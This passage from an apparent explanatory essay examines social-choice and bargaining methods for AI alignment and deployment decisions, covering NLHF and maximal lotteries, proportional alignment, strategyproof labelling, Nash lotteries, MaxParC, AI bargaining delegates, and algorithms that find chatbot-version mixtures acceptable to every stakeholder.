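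Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) doesn't use the scores. It compares two models by how often people prefer one's answers to the other's, and looks for a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the maximal-lottery game. If $P$ is the share of people who prefer one answer to another, counting ties as half, the margin as a share of all voters is $2P-1$. Doubling every payoff and subtracting 1 doesn't change the best strategy, so both games have the same solution.

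They tested the idea on copies of Gemma 2 2b, a small Google model, using 2,048 comparisons by simulated voters and a single question about the model's favourite colour. In the five-person example, the model trained with ordinary RLHF nearly always answered red, and one trained with a method from the NLHF family nearly always answered blue. When they gave the voters cyclic preferences instead, the NLHF-style model named each colour about a third of the time. The RLHF model always said green, even though green had no more support than the other colours, because ordinary training can magnify a small accidental difference in scores.

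This is good evidence that the algebra works, but weak evidence about real training, because the only possible answers were three one-word colours and the researchers built the cycle into the data. They also drew 10% of each NLHF training batch evenly from the three colours.

Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which changes the voting rule. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats the starting model as a second input alongside the votes. It proves that NLHF violates monotonicity exactly when the penalty is below a certain bound. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, never violates it. The paper also shows that splitting NLHF training into stages can make the result depend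 on the order of the feedback. Under both methods, the probabilities depend on the starting model as well as the votes, which would be strange in a stakeholder lottery unless everyone had agreed on the starting point.

A better argument for NLHF is based on total welfare. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons, a maximal lottery has essentially the smallest possible worst-case loss of total welfare. The result assumes that annotators choose according to the same S-shaped formula that reward models use.

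The lottery also depends heavily on whom the developer asks. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses the rule to compare AI models and gives an example with two language groups. Among English speakers, one model beats the rest and gets probability 1, while in the other group the lottery splits the probability among several models. Small changes in the mix of the two groups can shift the probabilities sharply, even when the majority preference between each pair of models stays the same.

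### Giving minorities a share

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, both RLHF and NLHF, without a penalty, always give the first answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes population-proportional alignment, under which an option's probability must be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Random ballot meets this standard perfectly, but a developer can't run it on pooled comparisons, because they don't show how many people rank each option first. Suppose half a population ranks open release first, staged release second and withholding third, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every head-to-head vote is a tie, and half the population ranks open release first. If half instead ranks them staged, open, withheld and the other half ranks them in reverse, every vote is still a tie, but nobody ranks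 open release first.

Comparisons do limit the share of people who can rank an option first, because that share can't exceed the option's worst head-to-head share. Kim and colleagues make each option's probability proportional to this limit. In the running example, the limits are 45% for open release, 55% for staged release and 35% for withholding, which give probabilities of about 33%, 41% and 26%. All three groups do better than under random ballot, but worse than with a guaranteed staged release. Kim and colleagues prove that the conflict is general, since a rule that always adopts the Condorcet winner gives no chance to the options other people prefer.

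The rule limits how far a group can inflate its favourite's chances. If the 45 supporters of open release falsely rank staged release last, the chance of open release rises from 33% to 45%, which is their true share and the most they can achieve. At their actual values, this would lower their expected utility from 0.66 to 0.61. If they valued staged release at only 0.4, it would raise their expected utility, so the rule is not strategyproof.

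Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and NLHF each chose films that people preferred to a random pick about 77% of the time, but gave some groups' favourites no chance of being chosen. People preferred the proportional rule's choices to a random pick about 60% of the time, and the rule gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional share. The results were weaker with language models. On one set of questions, where groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted, the rule gave every group's favourite at least 14% of its proportional share, compared with 13% for DPO. An AI model did the labelling in that test, and the researchers think its errors hid some of the difference.

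### Strategic labellers

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied labellers who misreport their preferences to steer the model. They prove that a single such labeller can almost completely ruin the result of one existing method. In their example, a labeller who disagrees with the others claims to care strongly about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, which moves the model away from what the others want.

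Preventing such lies can lower total welfare. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ labellers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total. Random ballot could do this badly if 100 people each had a different favourite that was worthless to everyone else, but all valued a compromise at nearly 1. Each person would then have a 1% chance of getting their favourite and would otherwise get nothing. The usual loss may be much smaller. In the running example, random ballot achieves about 64% of the welfare that staged release would, if everyone's scores count equally.

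Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each labeller's values separately and taking the median for each feature, so that an extreme report has little effect. They combine this with cautious estimates of welfare. Labellers then have less incentive to lie as they make more comparisons, provided the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. Developers often can't do that in release decisions, since stricter checks like those on Astra can also slow legitimate work.

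A newer result is more favourable to ordinary training. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that training on pooled comparisons is strategyproof if labellers always choose the answer they value more and the training questions match those the model will face in use. They assume people's values are a weighted sum of known features. If each labeller also has the same influence on every question, the outcome is equivalent on average to a random dictatorship, in which the model answers each question as a randomly chosen labeller would.

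The condition about consistent choices explains much of the contrast with Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose labellers choose with some randomness. A person with a mild preference might pick the better answer 55% of the time, and could exaggerate by picking it every time. If everyone already picks their preferred answer every time, nobody can exaggerate in this way. The guarantee also covers only a model that answers with the probabilities it learned. If further training makes the model always give the top-scoring answer, the guarantee no longer applies, and labellers can again face the incentives of the Borda count.

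### From many answers to one release

A chatbot that varies its answers behaves like a routing mixture. Over many requests, each group gets the answers it prefers about as often as the probabilities imply, whereas a one-off draw gives one group everything. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single fixed model can reproduce a random dictatorship, but only in its average effect on each person. That average is a reasonable measure when each answer matters little, but a poor one when a single outcome could be catastrophic.

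The difference is clearest when preferences form a cycle. If someone dislikes the answer "green", the next person to ask may well get "blue". In the cycle of 99 stakeholders, whichever release policy the draw picks, 66 people would all prefer one particular alternative, and they would have to live with the result. They might reasonably ask for another vote. The colour experiment doesn't show whether they would accept the draw, because its voters were simulated and had nothing at stake.

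Many of the theorems about ballots also apply to deployment decisions, since they don't depend on whether the options are chatbot answers or release policies. Some difficulties in training disappear, because the organiser can ask a panel of 100 stakeholders for their first choices instead of inferring them from pooled comparisons.

The budget example from Brandl and Brandt suggests another test, which is whether the options can be blended. Their solution gives budget C a weight of two thirds, but the delegates don't have to draw lots because they can blend the budgets and spend 25% of the money on education. A developer can sometimes do the same by routing requests between versions of a system. It can't divide an open release of a model this way, so for that decision the same numbers would have to be the odds in a single draw.

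## Bargaining over probabilities

Suppose the developer could not stage a release, so the 100 stakeholders had to choose between opening the system to everyone and withholding it. If 65 preferred open release and 35 preferred withholding, they would have nothing to trade, because switching from one option to the other would help one side only at the other's expense. With a lottery, they could bargain over whether open release should have a 65% or a 55% chance, and one side could accept a lower chance of getting its preferred option in return for a concession on something else.

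Much of the thinking about such bargains comes from philosophers who ask what a person should do when torn between several moral theories. They imagine each theory as a party to a negotiation, weighted by the person's confidence in it. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) show that the outcome depends heavily on whether a good compromise exists. If two parties rank the only two options in opposite order, and each expects its worst result if talks fail, the standard bargaining solution is a lottery whose odds match their weights. Suppose there is also a third option that both value at 0.7, while each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. The solution then picks the third option for certain, as long as neither party has more than 70% of the weight. Parties who are free to agree on a lottery may therefore settle on a compromise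 instead.

### How the fallback shapes the deal

The fallback, which is what happens if bargaining fails, sets the least each party will accept. The table lists three possible fallbacks for the running example, with the value of each one to each group and the deal it leads to.

| Fallback | The 45 (open first) | The 35 (withheld first) | The 20 (staged first) | Result of bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
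| Open release | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Open release |
| Withholding | 0 | 1 | 0 | Withholding |
| Random ballot | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.425 | Staged release |

With either of the first two fallbacks, one group gets its preferred outcome by refusing every offer. Both fallbacks are plausible. A developer that has committed to a launch date has made open release the fallback, and where a regulator must approve the launch, the system is withheld if talks fail. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, describe the same problem in ordinary consensus procedures. A majority can get its way by waiting for talks to fail if a majority vote follows, and supporters of the status quo can block a decision indefinitely if any change requires consensus.

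Random ballot gives every group something to lose, because all three prefer a guaranteed staged release to the draw. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, built a voting method on this idea. Each voter fills in a consensus ballot and a fallback ballot. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise the organisers draw one fallback ballot and adopt its choice. If all 100 stakeholders write "staged" on their consensus ballots, nobody can do better by writing something else, because that would trigger the draw.

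This gives up some of random ballot's simplicity, because a voter's best consensus ballot depends on what the others will write. *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2014) shows that rules allowing this kind of dependence can make some voters better off than random dictatorship does, and none worse off. The need for unanimity is a bigger practical problem. If one of the 35 valued staged release at only 0.4, that person would prefer the draw, worth 0.43 to them, and could force it on the other 99.

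### Threatening a draw

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses the same threat without requiring unanimity. It imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's confidence in it. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which the delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes and propose new options. Each delegate then casts one vote, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a party with 60% of the delegates has a reason to win over the other 40%, since every vote against it adds to the chance of a result it dislikes.

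Newberry and Ord give the example of a woman choosing between a pork pie, pasta with clams and a lentil curry. The theory that favours the pie has the most delegates, 40 out of 100, but the other 60 strongly object to the pie. They expect the negotiation to settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly oppose.

Newberry and Ord are less happy that the draw could still pick something almost nobody wants. Their remedy is to have the delegates negotiate as if a draw will follow, and then to decide by plurality vote. This works only if the delegates don't know about the vote, which can be stipulated for imaginary delegates. Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would find out, and stakeholders in a deployment decision would too. A developer could program software delegates to bargain as though the draw were real, but the people instructing them would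 know that a plurality vote decides, and the 45 who want open release would have good reason to hold out for it. With real people, the organisers probably have to be willing to carry out the draw.

Whether the threat of a lottery produces a compromise depends on the options. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) treats moral theories as negotiators, each holding a lottery ticket that may entitle it to make the decision. They can strike deals before the draw. In one case, a mine is flooding, with giraffes in one shaft and canaries in the other. Two equally weighted theories disagree about which shaft to block, because one of them counts a canary's life for only a quarter of a giraffe's. A coin toss between the shafts is worth 15 to one theory and 7.5 to the other. Leaving both shafts unblocked saves some of each species and is worth 16 and 8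 respectively, so they agree to that instead.

In their other case, a person has 10% confidence in a theory that says to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% confidence in a theory that forbids it. No compromise exists, so the lottery leaves a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three offer a second version of their bargaining theory, which skips the draw and takes whichever action has the highest probability after bargaining. But that version depends on the same pretence as Newberry and Ord's plurality vote, so it would face the same difficulty with real stakeholders.

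### The Nash lottery

Software can calculate a bargain from the parties' scores instead of leaving them to negotiate. The mathematician John Nash proposed the usual formula in 1950. For each possible agreement, the software calculates how much each party gains over the fallback and multiplies the gains together, then picks the agreement with the largest product. Multiplication favours even gains. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6, because 16 is more than 12. The formula also avoids comparing one person's scores with another's, since multiplying all of one party's scores by ten makes every product ten times larger and leaves the winner unchanged.

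The Nash lottery applies this formula to probabilities, with a score of 0 serving as everyone's fallback. It chooses the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_i \ln\Bigl(\sum_x p_x\,u_{ix}\Bigr),$$

where $p_x$ is the probability of option $x$ and $u_{ix}$ is its value to stakeholder $i$. The sum inside the brackets is that stakeholder's expected utility, $U_i$. Adding logarithms picks the same lottery as multiplying the expected utilities.

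A simple test shows whether a lottery is the best one. Moving a little probability to option $x$ raises the total only if the ratio of $u_{ix}$ to $U_i$ averages more than 1 across the stakeholders. With $N$ stakeholders, the best lottery therefore satisfies

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{u_{ix}}{U_i} \le 1 \quad\text{for every option } x.$$

In the running example, a guaranteed staged release gives the three groups values of 0.8, 0.8 and 1. The average ratio is then about 0.66 for open release and 0.44 for withholding. Both are below 1, so the Nash lottery gives staged release probability 1. It would still do so if the 45 valued staged release at 0.5 and the 35 valued it at 0.35.

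Suppose instead that both large groups value staged release at only 0.3. The ratio for open release rises to 1.6, and certainty is no longer the best answer. The Nash lottery becomes about 54% open, 15% staged and 30% withheld. This is worse for the 35 than random ballot:

| Staged release worth 0.3 to the large groups | The 45 | The 35 | The 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash lottery | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.425 |
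| Random ballot | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.425 |

If random ballot were the fallback when talks failed, the 35 would refuse the Nash lottery. At these values, no lottery improves on random ballot for one group without hurting another, so bargaining would leave random ballot in place. An organiser who adopts the Nash lottery has therefore also chosen a fallback, even if nobody discussed it, and here that choice leaves the 35 with about 15% less expected utility than under random ballot.

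The test also implies what Heitzig and colleagues call proportional power. Suppose $m$ stakeholders give one option a score of 1 and everything else 0. Each then has an expected utility equal to that option's probability, $p$. The test requires $m/p$ to be no more than $N$, so $p$ must be at least $m/N$. Any 35 of the 100 can therefore secure a 35% chance for an option of their choice, whatever the others do. Under plurality and the other familiar majority methods, any 51 can guarantee their choice, which leaves the other 49 unable to guarantee any option a chance. Heitzig and colleagues also show that only the logarithm gives the formula this property.

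Proportional power lets a group promote an option, which is less useful to people who mainly want to prevent one. The 35 can guarantee withholding a 35% chance, but they can't stop open release from getting the other 65%.

Groups can also gain from exaggerating their preferences in the Nash lottery. If the 45 falsely score staged release at 0, it goes from being certain to having a 48% chance, and open release gets the other 52%. The 45's expected utility rises from 0.8 to 0.90, while the 35's falls to 0.38. If the 35 responded by also scoring staged release at 0, that option would drop out, leaving a 65% chance of open release and a 35% chance of withholding. All three groups would then do worse than if everyone had been honest.

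The Nash lottery's results can be hard to explain, too. Heitzig and colleagues give an example with two voters and three options, A, B and C. The first voter scores them 1/2, 1/6 and 0, and the second scores them 0, 3/4 and 1. The Nash lottery gives A a 25% chance and B 75%. If the first voter raises A's score to 1, the result becomes an even draw between A and C, so the chance of C, that voter's least favourite option, rises from zero to 50%.

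Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two further objections that bear on deployment. One is that the result depends on how many questions the parties bargain over at once. In their example, two equally weighted parties face two yes-or-no choices, and each party cares far more about one choice than the other. If they bargain over each choice separately, both are settled by coin toss, which is worth 0 to each party on average on a scale from −10 to 10. If they bargain over both together, each party gets its way on the choice it cares about, an outcome worth 9 to each. A developer that puts the launch date and the monitoring rules into a single negotiation may therefore not need a lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence as a flaw in the theory, because the theory has no rule for how broad the negotiation should be. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that it should cover whatever plans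 the decision-maker can settle on now, which for a developer would usually include both questions.

Their other objection is that the formula uses only expected utilities, so it doesn't distinguish splitting something from gambling with it. It gives the same score to dividing a charity budget and to tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum, although people who want to divide the money would rarely be as happy with the coin. It also scores a routing mixture the same as a one-off draw with the same probabilities, although their outcomes can be very different.

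### MaxParC, or approval with conditions

Heitzig and colleagues prefer a different method called Maximal Partial Consensus, or MaxParC. As in random ballot, each of $N$ voters starts with control of $1/N$ of the winning probability. Voters can move their share from their favourite to a compromise, on the condition that enough others do the same.

Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means that the voter approves the option if fewer than 30% of voters don't. Zero means the voter never approves it, and 100 means the voter always does. Because these conditions depend on one another, the organisers sort the ballots for each option from the lowest rating to the highest and find the first ballot whose rating is greater than the percentage of ballots before it. That ballot and all the later ones count as approving the option. Each voter's share of the probability then goes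 to whichever option has the most approvals among those the voter approves, and the final draw uses the resulting probabilities.

Suppose the 45 and the 35 all rate staged release at 30, the 20 rate it at 100, and everyone gives 100 to their favourite and 0 to the remaining option. The first ballot in the line for staged release has no ballots before it, and its rating of 30 is greater than 0, so all 100 ballots count as approving. Every share moves to staged release, which wins for certain. If all 35 supporters of withholding change their rating of staged release to 0, then 35% of voters don't approve. That exceeds the 45's rating of 30, so their shares return to open release. This restores the random ballot result, where the 35 get 0.51 instead of 0.8.

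The choice of rating involves a trade-off. At 30, staged release survives up to 29 refusals, but those 29 people keep their own shares for withholding while everyone else compromises. At 1, nobody can take advantage in this way, but a single refusal ends the compromise. In the equilibrium that Heitzig and colleagues use in their proof for a full consensus, everyone gives the lowest rating that works, which is the most fragile choice. Real stakeholders would probably want to leave room for a few refusals, even though this would tempt some people to refuse.

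### Compromises among three factions

Heitzig and colleagues use an example with three factions to see what the two methods add to random ballot. Each faction has its own favourite (X1, X2 or X3), which is worthless to the other two factions. There may also be an option Y that the first two factions like nearly as much as their favourites, and an option Z that everyone likes. In the table, the factions have 55, 25 and 20 voters, Y is worth 0.9 to the first two, and Z is worth 0.8 to all three.

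| Situation | Result | First faction | Second faction | Third faction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, strategic voters | X1 for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MaxParC, no compromise available | X1 55%, X2 25%, X3 20% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| MaxParC, Y available | Y 80%, X3 20% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| MaxParC, Y and Z available | Z for certain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When only Y is available, the first two factions rate it just above 20, because they know the third faction's 20 members won't approve it. Neither faction can then gain by withdrawing. If the second withdrew, the first would too, and the second's expected utility would drop from 0.72 to 0.25.

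This depends on the conditions. An earlier rule asks voters to say yes or no to each option, draws a ballot and adopts the most widely approved option on it. If everyone approved Z under that rule, the second faction could withdraw its approval, send its 25% to X2 and still receive Z the other 75% of the time. It would get 0.85 instead of 0.8, and the other factions would soon have reason to do the same.

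Heitzig and colleagues prove that under MaxParC the results with Y and with Z are strong equilibria, which means that no faction or alliance of factions can do better by changing its ballots. They conjecture that the same holds for the Nash lottery and have calculations that support this. The proofs assume that each faction acts as one, knows the sizes of the others and values the compromise highly enough. The proofs also don't show that voters would find the right ratings, although software that calculated the ratings might help.

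### Almost three million simulated decisions

Heitzig and colleagues simulated almost three million decision problems to test the methods under messier conditions. The simulated voters differed in their preferences and attitudes to risk, and voted honestly, lazily or strategically. Each group held several opinion polls and a main vote, and in an interactive phase voters could keep changing their ballots strategically. The researchers measured satisfaction from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for their favourite, and unpredictability by the entropy of the final lottery.

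| Method | Average satisfaction | Unpredictability compared with random ballot | Average probability of the likeliest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, approval and two similar methods | 67% | No chance except in ties | — |
| MaxParC | 61% | 56% | 69% |
| Nash lottery | 61% | 77% | 56% |
| Random ballot | 57% | 100% | — |

MaxParC recovered less than half of the satisfaction lost under random ballot, and a simple rule that adopts Condorcet winners also averaged 61% without drawing lots. Heitzig and colleagues describe MaxParC as rarely using coin flips, but in the simulations one option was certain to win in only about 19% of cases under MaxParC and 11% under the Nash lottery.

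They put more weight on inequality. They compared the gap between the average and the worst-off voter under range voting, which adds up everyone's scores, with the difference in average utility between range voting and MaxParC. In over three quarters of the problems, the first was at least seven times as large as the second. This comparison is a fair measure of how hard a majority result can be on the losers. It doesn't show that MaxParC would treat the losers better after the draw, because a lottery evens out what people can expect beforehand but still leaves some of them with a bad result.

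The results also depended on the kind of disagreement. When the simulation assigned preferences at random, the lotteries did well on a measure that combines average welfare with equality. When voters and options had positions in a policy space, there was often a central option that most voters preferred to any gamble, and the majority methods usually selected it. The running example is more like the second case because staged release is a middle option.

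### Which deployment decisions are small enough

Heitzig and colleagues propose these methods for decisions that a group makes often and that are "not momentous", such as the day-to-day management of shared affairs. The methods are fair because the results average out over many draws. If no compromise emerges, the 35 have a 65% chance of getting nothing from a single decision. Over four decisions, the chance of getting nothing falls to 18%, and over 50 they can expect to win 17 or 18 times. A developer makes few major releases in a year, and winning a minor decision does little to make up for losing a major one.

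Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, give the example of a newly married couple. Few people would toss a coin to decide which spouse should rule the household, but tossing coins over the couple's many everyday disagreements would be more reasonable. This suggests breaking a large decision into smaller ones, as a staged release does.

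However, breaking up a decision makes things worse if one of the options is irreversible. If a developer held a monthly draw with a 5% chance of publishing a model's weights, each draw would look fairly safe, but the chance of publication within a year would be 46%. A deployment decision therefore has to be reversible, as well as frequent and low in stakes, to be settled this way. Choosing which of two equally safe versions of an assistant will be the default next month could qualify, and so could choosing the order in which vetted research groups receive access. Publishing weights or opening a model's strongest hacking abilities to everyone could not qualify.

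As with random ballot, stubborn voters can always secure a small chance for an extreme option, so Heitzig and colleagues want to exclude any option that violates basic rights. They also note that the same calculations can divide a resource without a draw, for example by turning probabilities into seats in a parliament. A developer could use MaxParC to divide a safety-testing budget among competing concerns, which would avoid most of the difficulties with one-off draws.

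### When AI agents do the bargaining

Under all these methods, the outcome depends on how hard each side bargains. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a purpose-built statistical program. Players traded coloured chips, whose value to each player was partly private, in groups of three made up only of people or only of one kind of agent. In the medium-difficulty game, GPT-4o captured 62% of the possible gains and people captured 59%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more than they asked for and accepted most proposals, which sometimes left them without the chips for a better trade later. The statistical program made demanding offers that were often rejected, but it still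 did best, capturing 74% to 80% of the possible gains across the three versions of the game.

These models are old, and newer ones may well bargain harder. But the example shows why an organiser should test how delegates bargain as well as how often they reach agreement. Under MaxParC, an accommodating delegate would hurt the stakeholders it represents. If the delegates for the 45 rated staged release at 100, the 35 could rate it at 0 without losing anything. The result would be a 65% chance of staged release and a 35% chance of withholding. That would be worth 0.87 to the 35 and 0.52 to the 45, who would have got 0.61 from random ballot.

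People may also treat a delegate worse because it is an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. Any two members, or all three, could agree on how to split 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although every player was human. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. Worse terms accounted for 71% of the gap, and being left out of deals accounted for the rest. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the opponent labelled as human and 2.4 to the one labelled as AI.

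Telling players that the AI was acting for a person didn't clearly help. The gap was £0.16 per round when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.15 when they described it as a delegate, though a modest difference is still possible. A small patients' group that sends a software delegate to negotiate with a company's human lawyers might therefore get a worse deal for reasons unrelated to its case. The problem should be smaller if every stakeholder uses a delegate or if the negotiators can't see which parties are software. A formula such as MaxParC's uses only the ratings, so labeling a party as software can change the result only if it changes how people rate the options.

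## Finding a mixture that every stakeholder accepts

The Nash lottery and MaxParC both start from numbers that stakeholders supply, but some stakeholders can't or won't supply them. A hospital may refuse to share the private test questions it uses to judge a chatbot, and a regulator may have only a legal text that doesn't translate into scores. Both can still say whether a concrete proposal passes, and the yes-or-no method of Choo and colleagues requires only that answer. Their method blocks a deployment if it fails even one stakeholder's standard.

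Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, give an example with two versions of a chatbot. With the strict version, 0.2% of risky prompts get a harmful reply and 12% of harmless requests get a refusal. For the lenient version the rates are 1% and 2%. A safety team accepts at most 0.5% harmful replies and a hospital accepts at most 9% refusals, so neither version satisfies both. But the developer can route each conversation to a version picked at random. If a share $s$ goes to the strict version, the rates in per cent are

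$$\text{harmful replies} = 1 - 0.8s, \qquad \text{refusals} = 2 + 10s.$$

Sending two thirds of conversations to the strict version gives about 0.47% harmful replies and 8.7% refusals, which meets both limits, as would any share from 62.5% to 70%. Assigning conversations at random therefore allows a compromise between two unacceptable options without anyone having to build a third version.

### The geometry of acceptance

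In the general model, stakeholder $i$ gives each option a score between 0 and 1. A mixture's expected score $U_i$ is calculated like an expected utility, and the stakeholder accepts the mixture exactly when $U_i \ge \tau_i$, where $\tau_i$ is their acceptability threshold.

The software receives only each stakeholder's yes or no, not the scores or threshold behind it. A score can express a feeling, but it can also be any other quantity that averages over requests, such as the share of risky prompts a version handles safely. No one compares one stakeholder's scores with another's, because each stakeholder's average only has to clear that stakeholder's own threshold.

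With two options, the possible mixtures form a line, and each stakeholder accepts a stretch that starts at one end. The hospital accepts mixtures from 0% to 70% strict, and the safety team accepts those from 62.5% to 100%. With three options, the mixtures fill a triangle whose corners are the pure options. Each stakeholder has a straight line that cuts the triangle in two, and accepts the mixtures on one side of it. There is a mixture that everybody accepts if all these regions overlap.

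Choo and colleagues give an example in which the overlap lies in the middle of the triangle:

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Every option falls short for somebody. A mixture of 25% option 1, 60% option 2 and 15% option 3 clears all three thresholds.

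### Learning one stakeholder's boundary

The software first asks a stakeholder about each pure option. If they accept all of them or reject all of them, they will give the same answer for any mixture. Otherwise the software takes one option they reject and one they accept, and searches between the two for the point where the answer changes. The hospital, for example, rejects the strict version and accepts the lenient one. It accepts an even split, rejects 75% strict, accepts 62.5%, accepts 68.75%, and so on. Each answer halves the range in which its limit of 70% can lie.

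For $m$ options, $m-1$ such turning points determine the boundary, much as two points determine a line. To find each one exactly, Choo and colleagues assume that all scores and thresholds are multiples of a small step $\varepsilon$. Every turning point is then a fraction with a denominator of at most $1/\varepsilon$. Any two different fractions of this kind are at least $\varepsilon^2$ apart, so once the range is narrower than $\varepsilon^2$, only one candidate remains. With ten options and a step of 1/32, this takes 10 questions about pure options and 11 for each of nine turning points, or 109 in all.

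Some assumption about precision is unavoidable. If one stakeholder wants at least a share $t$ of the strict version and another wants at most $t$, only one mixture satisfies both, and a finite series of yes-or-no answers can't identify an arbitrary real number. In practice the assumption does little harm. If scores and thresholds are each rounded by up to $\varepsilon$, a mixture that clears every true threshold by at least $2\varepsilon$ still passes, and any mixture that passes misses a true threshold by at most $2\varepsilon$.

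### How many questions it takes

A developer could learn all $n$ boundaries and then solve a routine linear program to look for an overlap. Choo and colleagues try to avoid most of that work. Their first method proposes a mixture and asks the stakeholders about it one by one. When a stakeholder rejects it, the software learns that stakeholder's boundary, finds a mixture that satisfies every boundary it knows, and starts again. Only stakeholders who object have to answer the long series of questions.

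In each round, the second method draws a small random sample of stakeholders, learns their boundaries, proposes a mixture that suits them, and checks it with everybody. Those who reject it become twice as likely to be drawn in the next round. This works because a small group of at most $m$ stakeholders is enough to determine the answer, and every failed proposal is rejected by at least one of them.

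| Task | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Learn one stakeholder's boundary | $O(m\log(1/\varepsilon))$ |
| Find a mixture or show there is none, first method | $O(n^2 + nm\log(1/\varepsilon))$ |
| The same, second method, on average | $O\bigl(m\log(1/\varepsilon)\cdot\min\{n,\,m^3\log n\} + mn\log n\bigr)$ |
| Minimum for any method that is always right, in the worst case | $\Omega((n-\min\{n,m\}) + (\min\{n,m\}-1)\log(1/\varepsilon))$ |

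The symbols $O$ and $\Omega$ give upper and lower limits on how fast the number grows, up to a constant factor. The $n^2$ in the second row comes from going back to everyone after each objection. With a short menu and very many stakeholders, the second method finds only a small fraction of the boundaries. A good guess about who is hardest to please also helps the first method, because those people can be asked first.

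Every method has to ask each stakeholder at least once, though, because even when a mixture looks acceptable, a stakeholder who hasn't answered might reject everything. That is reasonable for a dozen internal teams and a few regulators, but hopeless for a million customers.

### When no mixture exists

Now suppose a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%. At least 87.5% of conversations must then go to the strict version, but the hospital allows at most 70%, so agreement is impossible. The software can prove this. It can also identify stakeholders whose demands conflict, using the answers it already has. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, implies that if no mixture of $m$ options satisfies everyone, then some group of at most $m$ stakeholders already has incompatible demands. Here the software would identify the regulator and the hospital, and the developer would know that further talks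 with the safety team would not resolve the conflict.

The certificate applies only to the current menu. A new version with 0.3% harmful replies and 8% refusals would pass all three tests by itself. Similarly, in the running example of 100 stakeholders, suppose the 45 need an expected utility of at least 0.6 and the 35 at least 0.5. With only open release and withholding on the menu, the first group needs a 60% chance of one and the second a 50% chance of the other, which is impossible because the chances total more than 100%. Adding staged release, worth 0.8 to each group, removes the conflict.

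The developer can't learn from the certificate who ought to give way. Keeping the old system doesn't avoid the choice, because somebody may reject that option too.

### Leaving as few people unsatisfied as possible

Teh and Goldberg therefore look for the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject. For the chatbot, this is how some of the possible mixtures compare:

| Share to the strict version | Harmful replies | Refusals | Who rejects |
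|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 0.47% | 8.7% | Regulator |
| 78.75% | 0.37% | 9.9% | Regulator and hospital |
| 87.5% | 0.30% | 10.75% | Hospital |
| 100% | 0.20% | 12% | Hospital |

Three of the four rows leave one stakeholder unsatisfied, so counting unsatisfied stakeholders doesn't determine whether the developer should disappoint the regulator or the hospital. If two more hospitals had the same limit as the first, the count would favor disappointing the regulator, which is strange because the regulator's limit is a legal cap. Counting makes more sense when there are many broadly similar stakeholders, such as customers with different tolerances for refusals.

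Even a developer who knows every boundary may find the best mixture hard to compute. Choo and colleagues had shown that the problem is NP-hard, and Teh and Goldberg prove that it is APX-hard, so unless P = NP no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the optimum on every instance. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of choosing the fewest junctions in a road network so that every road has a chosen junction at at least one end. Each of the $q$ junctions becomes an option, with one stakeholder who requires it to have probability at least $1/q$. For each road, a large bloc of stakeholders rejects any mixture that gives the options at its two ends more than $1/q$ in total. A spare option takes up any leftover probability. The blocs are large enough that losing one is never worthwhile, so at most one of the two options joined by a road can have its $1/q$. The junctions whose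 stakeholders miss out therefore include at least one end of every road, and minimizing rejections amounts to choosing the fewest such junctions.

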